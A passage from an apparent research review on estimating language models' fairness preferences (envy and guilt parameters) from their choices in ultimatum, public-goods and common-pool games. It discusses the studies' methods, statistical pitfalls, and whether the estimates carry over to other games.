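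The share a model offers can also depend on the size of the pie. Regression estimates for the DeepSeek model imply that, when playing for itself, it offers another AI about 54% of $10 but only 6% of $10,000, and offers a person about half of either amount. If a player has fixed values of α and β and expects the same shares to be acceptable whatever the pie's size, the best share to offer doesn't change with the size.

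It would be convenient to calculate a model's guilt directly from its average ultimatum offer, without measuring beliefs. These results show three problems with doing so:

- The same offers fit very different values of β. In the 80–20 game, GPT-4o's average offer was about 48 points. This requires a β of only 0.07 at its stated beliefs, but 0.41 if it expected responders to accept as often as people did.
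- An average can describe an agent that doesn't exist, as with Llama 3.3. In the linear model, a proposer who is certain of acceptance offers nothing or half, so an average of 25% could come from equal numbers of each.
- Guilt can't explain average offers above half, such as Llama 3.2's 68%, which must come from fear of rejection, altruism or an error.

Araujo and Uhlig also examined the models' explanations for their offers. Many of the generous proposals were justified on the grounds that a larger offer was more likely to be accepted. For example, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to another AI so that the proposer would probably receive something. Other explanations misunderstood the game. Some, for instance, recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, although the players met only once. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model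 arrived at its offer.

They then calculated how much money each model gave up as proposer. For a human responder, they assumed a threshold of 25%. For an AI responder, they used the average threshold that the same model gave as responder. If the threshold is 25%, a proposer can keep at most 75%, so one who splits the money equally gives up (75 − 50)/75 = 33% of the possible payoff.

Llama 3.3 forwent 96% when it played for itself against an AI, because it gave nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini also forwent 96% when it advised a person playing against an AI, but because it offered too little. Its offers in that setting averaged about 1% of the pie, so a loss this large must have come from offers below the assumed threshold. Slightly larger offers would have secured almost the entire pie.

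Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models don't aim to maximise the proposer's payoff, and suggest that training for helpfulness may be responsible. The generous offers to AIs are strong evidence for the first point. The evidence from games against people is weaker, because the calculation treats the responder's threshold as known. A proposer who is unsure whether the responder will insist on 20% or 40% has good reason to offer more than 25%, even if they care only about money. The study doesn't compare the same model before and after helpfulness training, so it doesn't test the role of that training.

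### Are repeated answers a population?

When 50 people take part in an experiment, the standard error describes how much the estimate would vary with another group of participants. Fifty answers from GPT-4o all come from one model, and they differ because it samples words from a probability distribution. Their standard error describes only how much the estimate would vary if a researcher asked the same model the same questions again.

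Lu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.014 for GPT-4o's guilt and 0.005 for its envy. Running 100 times as many sessions would reduce these to about a tenth, but it wouldn't show how GPT-4o responds to other instructions. The two published estimates of its envy, 0.035 and 0.18, differ by 28 times the standard error for envy, which doesn't account for whatever causes the difference.

A session doesn't correspond to a person either. Lu and colleagues ran every game as a separate conversation, so GPT-4o's answer in one game could not affect its answer in the next. Swapping answers to the same game between sessions would have changed nothing that matters. Mixture models identify lasting types from the links between one person's answers, and separate conversations with a single language model contain no such types. If GPT-4o rejects the 85–15 split in 46% of conversations, that figure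 is one player's probability of rejecting it, not the share of a population that is envious.

Repeating a setting still helps to measure choice probabilities, but further repetitions soon add little. Araujo and Uhlig started with 100 repetitions per setting and reduced this to 50 because the answers hardly varied. They also discarded incomplete or inconsistent replies, which left 597 thresholds for Llama 3.2 but 1,400 for Gemma 3. If a model gives more unusable replies in some settings than in others, its overall average underweights those settings.

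To generalize about language models, researchers need to sample from the models, system prompts, and descriptions of the game and opponents used in practice. They could then estimate how much of the variation in α and β comes from each, as Nunnari and Pozzi did for studies of people. But six or ten models chosen for convenience are not a random sample of those in use. A firm that wants to know how its own bargaining agent will behave needs estimates for that model with its actual instructions, and the average across models may not help much.

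### Newer models

The estimates for GPT-4o don't describe later OpenAI models. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models from January and April 2025 that reason in writing before they answer. Both almost never cooperated, invested or returned money. As proposers they chose the unequal split in 98% and 99% of cases, and as responders they accepted it every time. Their behavior was the opposite of GPT-4o's, although Chen and colleagues write that other frontier models behave much like GPT-4o.

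Lu and colleagues don't estimate parameters for the two models, but the models' choices imply upper bounds. Because the models always accept the 85–15 split, α is at most about 0.07. In one prisoner's dilemma, a second mover who defects against a cooperator gains only 5 points and ends up 60 ahead. Both models almost always defected there, so β is at most 5/60, or about 0.08. GPT-5 mini's low offers and thresholds in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment also suggest little envy or guilt.

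These limits may reflect obedience more than selfishness. Players were instructed to maximise their points, and o3-mini and o4-mini may have followed that instruction more successfully than GPT-4o did. Running the same games with no stated goal, or with an instruction to consider both players, would show how much of the difference remains. Cook and colleagues, like Araujo and Uhlig, tested only models from before 2026.

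## Do estimates for language models carry over to other games?

An owner who measures an AI agent's preferences in one game usually wants to know how the agent will act in another. Abels and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by fitting preferences to language models' choices in three games, predicting choices they had not used for fitting, and comparing the results with standard preference tests.

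In all three games, two players choose at the same time and neither makes an offer that the other can refuse, so none of the games involves bargaining. The study still matters for bargaining because its method is meant to separate preferences from planning errors and doesn't require guessing what the agent believes.

### Three dilemmas with a scripted partner

A language model plays against a simple program for one to five rounds. In every round, each player receives 10 tokens and picks a whole number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, this number is how many tokens the player contributes. Each contributed token gives less than one token back to the contributor and some to the partner, for a total of more than one token.

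In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round if their total contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock, which regrows but can collapse. Choices in all three games also change an environmental score, which doesn't affect anyone's earnings.

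Abels and colleagues drew 500 random scenarios for each game. They varied the number of rounds, the returns, the players' starting money, the environmental stakes and the partner's behaviour, so that different motives would favour different choices. In some public goods scenarios, for example, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment. They tested three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Under each set of instructions, each model played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. Repeating scenarios shows how random a model's choices are, and varying them shows what it trades off.

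### Preferences and planning in one model

Let X be the agent's total money, Y the partner's and E the environmental score. The agent's utility is

U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + nE} / 10.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money, q is the weight on inequality, and n is the weight on the environment. A negative q means that the agent likes unequal payoffs. The absolute values of m, q and n add up to 1, which fixes the scale of utility.

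When the environment plays no role, dividing by m turns this into the Fehr-Schmidt function with

α = q/m − a and β = q/m + a.

Because a cannot be negative, β is never smaller than α. The function therefore can't describe someone who minds being behind more than being ahead, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed most people do. For example, a responder who refuses anything under 25% of the pie has an α of 0.5. Their β must then be at least 0.5, so as a dictator they would be willing to give away half the pie.

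Five more parameters turn utilities into choices.

| Parameter | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Precision (1/λ) | Picking a worse option, especially if little is lost |
| Discount factor δ | Giving later rounds less weight |
| One-step planning ω | Ignoring later rounds altogether in some decisions |
| Repetition b | Repeating or avoiding the last choice, whatever its value |
| Lapse rate ε | Occasionally choosing at random |

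To evaluate a choice, a planner adds the immediate change in utility to δ times the value of playing the remaining rounds as well as possible. A one-step planner looks only at the immediate change. The logit rule, with a bonus of b for the previous choice, turns each set of values into probabilities, P_full and P_one. The probability of a choice is then

(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε/11.

The last term keeps careless choices from distorting the estimates. If λ equals half a token, the logit rule makes a choice that loses 5 tokens about 22,000 times less likely than the best one. With a lapse rate of 5%, the same choice has a probability of at least 0.45%, so the other parameters no longer have to change to account for a single slip.

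### Two explanations for a low contribution

Suppose a public goods game has two rounds. Each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner, and in the second round the partner copies the agent's first contribution. For each token it contributes in the first round, the agent loses 0.4 immediately and gains 0.7 in the second round. A selfish agent that values both rounds equally therefore contributes everything in the first round, while a selfish agent that considers only the current round contributes nothing.

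Now suppose the agent can contribute only 0 or 10 tokens in the first round, and contributes 0. Before seeing this choice, the analyst considers four kinds of agent equally likely, all with λ equal to half a token.

| Weight on partner's money (a) | Weight on the next round | Chance of contributing nothing | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | 38% |
| 0 | Half | 0.73 | 28% |
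| 0.3 | None | 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.3 | Half | 0.09 | 3% |

The low contribution could come from a selfish agent that plans ahead a little or from a more generous one that doesn't plan ahead. Adding the first two rows gives a 66% probability that the agent is selfish. Assuming that the agent looks ahead raises this to 89%, while assuming one-step planning lowers it to 55%.

Abels and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for all their parameters at once. They draw many complete sets of parameters, each with probability proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The spread of *a* across these draws includes the uncertainty about planning, noise and habits. If they had fixed the planning parameters first, the estimate of *a* would have looked more certain than it is.

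Other scenarios can resolve the ambiguity. For example, planning doesn't matter in a single round where each contributed token returns 0.9 to both players. In that round, the selfish agent would contribute 10 tokens 12% of the time, compared with 98% for the agent with a = 0.3.

When choices could reflect either preferences or planning errors, the estimates depend more on the prior. Abels and colleagues' prior favours careful planners, giving one-step planning an average probability of 20%. If the analyst in the example had started with that figure, the probability that the agent is selfish would be 77% instead of 66%. Ambiguous choices therefore affect the estimated preferences more than the estimated planning errors. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the two jointly doesn't guarantee a unique separation between them.

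### Telling the agent how its partner will act

The value of a contribution also depends on how the partner will respond. Abels and colleagues wrote the partner's rule into the prompt and used the same rule to calculate the value of each choice, instead of asking the agents for their beliefs or assuming them. Some partners pick the same number every round. Others copy the agent's last choice, punish a selfish choice for one round, make up for the agent's last shortfall, or harvest less as the stock runs low.

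The analyst then doesn't have to guess what the agent expects, if the agent applies the rule correctly. But an agent might wrongly think that a copying partner will match its current contribution. In the last round of the example, it would expect each token to cost 0.4 and bring back 0.7, so it would contribute everything out of self-interest. The analyst, knowing that the partner can no longer respond, would conclude that a is above 0.36. Ignoring the rule would cause less error here, because the agent would choose like a one-step planner and ω could account for that.

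Language models do make mistakes of this sort. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used repeated games in which the prompt described two possible types of opponent. The models identified the opponent's type less reliably when they had to combine several steps of inference, even though they could do each step on its own.

Agents may also understand what they are told but fail to use it. In the bargaining experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents that knew the other side's preferences described them accurately early in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. GPT-4o's stated beliefs likewise seemed to have little effect on its ultimatum offers. A researcher could check whether an agent understands what it was told by having it predict its partner's next move before it chooses. Checking whether it uses that understanding would require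 changing the rule and seeing whether its choices change as they should.

### Instructions compared with inferred preferences

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 personas, which are descriptions of what the agent should value. One cares only about its own money, another cares equally about its own money and equality, and a third wants the largest possible gap between the players. For 23 of the personas, the researchers set numerical targets that give equal weight to whichever of money, inequality and the environment the persona cares about. The remaining persona cares about nothing and has no target. The table compares some targets with the average estimates.

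| Preference | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from preference tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the money weight (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (q) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The estimates track extreme instructions closely but don't separate intermediate ones well. In the games, agents with a target of one third for money looked almost the same as those with a target of one half. Across all preferences, the correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource dilemma and 0.83 in the preference tests. Correlations this high are easier to get when many targets lie at the ends of the scale.

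The same instruction could also have different effects in different games. Agents whose only goal was to protect the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the resource dilemma.

An agent may have followed its instruction even when the estimate differs from the target. An instruction to care deeply about both money and equality doesn't specify that a token of the agent's own money matters exactly as much as a one-token difference in payoffs, so an agent that gives money somewhat more weight is following a reasonable reading of it.

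The personas' preferences are also far from typical human ones. Every persona that values both money and equality has a target β of at least 1, while the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is 0.33. Distinguishing an agent with a β of 0.2 from one with 0.4 would be a harder test of the method, and it matters more for bargaining.

### Forecasts for new scenarios and new games

Abels and colleagues tested forecasts within each game by fitting the model to about three quarters of the scenarios and predicting the rest. They repeated this with different splits until they had predicted every scenario. They compared the full model with simpler ones. Some assumed that the agent had exactly the preferences in its instructions, and another estimated the preferences but assumed that the agent planned and chose almost perfectly.

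The full model generally predicted best. It beat a version with the instructed preferences on all six measures of accuracy in every game, by statistically significant margins, even though that version could fit its own planning and noise parameters. The estimated departures from the instructed preferences help predict choices in scenarios the analyst hasn't used for estimation, so they are not just estimation error.

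The test of transfer between games used all the parameters from one game and recalculated the value of each choice under the rules of another, without refitting anything. The benchmark was a player that has the instructed preferences, plans perfectly, and almost never errs. The transferred model usually predicted the agent's most likely choice at least as well as this benchmark. It did slightly worse when predicting Qwen's choices in the resource dilemma, and when using parameters from the resource dilemma to predict Muse's choices in the public goods game.

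The transferred model also forecast the whole distribution of choices better than the benchmark in every comparison. Its forecasts of the resulting payoffs and environmental scores were mixed, and those that used estimates from the resource dilemma to predict the public goods game were all worse than the benchmark. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma gave the best forecasts for the other two games. That dilemma resembles the public goods game in that contributing has a personal cost, and the resource dilemma in that too little restraint can lead to a shared loss.

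This is encouraging evidence that something carries over, but it doesn't show that preferences alone do. Abels and colleagues also transferred the noise, planning and habit parameters, and an agent that is equally erratic in both games would be easier to predict for that reason. The benchmark is also weak on measures that penalize overconfidence. It is a player that almost never errs, so it assigns nearly zero probability to any unexpected choice, and a model that allows for mistakes will easily beat it. The share of choices predicted correctly doesn't have this problem.

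The transfer scores also average over the 23 personas with targets. An agent receives the same persona in both games, so a successful forecast may mainly show that the agent interprets its instructions similarly in both. Such a forecast is useful to an owner who writes these instructions, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent without them would behave in a new game.

### From preference tests to games

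Agents without a persona provide the clearest comparison between the games and the preference tests. Of the 15 tests, ten are established and five are new. Many are dictator-style choices between allocations, and in others the agent chooses whether to give up tokens for an environmental cause.

All three language models gave the other player's money about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. They gave inequality little weight in either setting. These weights correspond to a Fehr-Schmidt α near −0.5 and β near 0.5 in the tests, and to values near zero for both in the games. The models' environmental weights were also much lower in the games.

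Abels and colleagues used the test estimates to predict choices in the last round of each game. All three models earned more in all three games than the estimates predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of their money but the estimates predicted a more balanced outcome. Poor planning can't explain the gap, because in the last round there are no later rounds to plan for.

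How the study handled beliefs may be part of the explanation. The recipients in the tests are passive people, but the prompt for a game describes a partner that follows a fixed rule, so an agent could reasonably infer that the partner is a program and care less about its earnings. The environmental outcomes in the games are also abstract units, while tokens in the tests go to an environmental organisation or retire emission permits. Finally, the supplement lists low reasoning effort for the tests but no setting for the games. A difference could matter because models that reason more may act more selfishly, as OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did compared with GPT-4o.

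With personas, the test estimates matched behaviour in a game more closely, but still less closely than estimates from another game did, particularly for money and the environment. Estimates from another game were generally about as informative as knowing the instructions themselves, and sometimes more so. Watching an agent in a related game therefore seems more useful for predicting its strategic behaviour than giving it a set of dictator choices. Cook and colleagues' finding that dictator divisions change with the wording also supports this.

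### The remaining gap for bargaining

In the three dilemmas, no player decides whether to give up some of its payoff to reject an offer. The utility function also has no term for reciprocity, so we can't use the estimates to predict how an agent would respond to an insulting offer. No agent had to estimate the chance that a responder would accept, which is the central problem for a proposer. Abels and colleagues note that they did not test unknown or adaptive partners, and that wrong expectations about such partners could distort the inferred preferences.

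Researchers could check which set of estimates better predicts bargaining by having the same three models play an ultimatum game. An agent with α and β near zero, as estimated from the games, would accept any positive offer and propose whatever maximised its own expected money. An agent that put equal weight on both players' money, as estimated from the tests, would also accept any offer, but it would propose the one most likely to be accepted, because it wouldn't care who got the money.

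According to Abels and colleagues, earlier studies typically estimated preferences within one task, described strategic behaviour without estimating preferences, or measured preferences without checking them in other strategic settings. Their study addresses this gap for social dilemmas, but not for two bargaining games.

Other recent work on bargaining agents has different aims. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B respond to ultimatum offers. They tried to make it more altruistic with a persona or by altering its internal activations. Across this and three other tasks, altering the activations often worked better than a basic persona, though the advantage narrowed when the prompts included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Responders' answers are a limited measure of altruism because a purely selfish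 responder already accepts every positive offer. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, study alternating offers but assign the agents' valuations in the prompt.

When an agent isn't told its partner's rule, the analyst has to infer what the agent assumed about it. According to Abels and colleagues, *Escaping the Nash trap* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this by using language models' choices in simultaneous-move games to estimate what the models assume about how opponents reason.

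Choices in the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, can reveal such assumptions. In a dollar version, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly $1 less than the other gets an extra $20. The best reply to a request for $20 is $19, and the best reply to $19 is $18. An agent that cares only about money and asks for $18 probably expects its opponent to ask for $19.

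A request for $15 suggests even deeper reasoning, but if the opponent asks for $20, it earns only $15, while a request for $19 would earn $39. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) makes the general point that neither deep reasoning nor equilibrium play is always the best response to an opponent who reasons less deeply. *CHBench* (2025) estimated how deeply six language models reason and found that a model's strategy in a given game changed only slightly with its opponent. The models may have predicted similar play from all opponents, or they may have failed to adjust to the differences.

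*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing the depth of reasoning in what a model writes about its opponent with the depth its action implies. In one condition the researchers tell the model how deeply the opponent reasons, and in the other the model has to infer this from the opponent's past moves. A similar comparison could show whether a proposer bases its offer on the chance of acceptance it states. But the $18 request reveals a belief only because the example assumes that the agent wants only money. That assumption is in question in bargaining, so researchers would first need to estimate the agent's preferences from choices that don't depend on beliefs, such as its answers as a responder.
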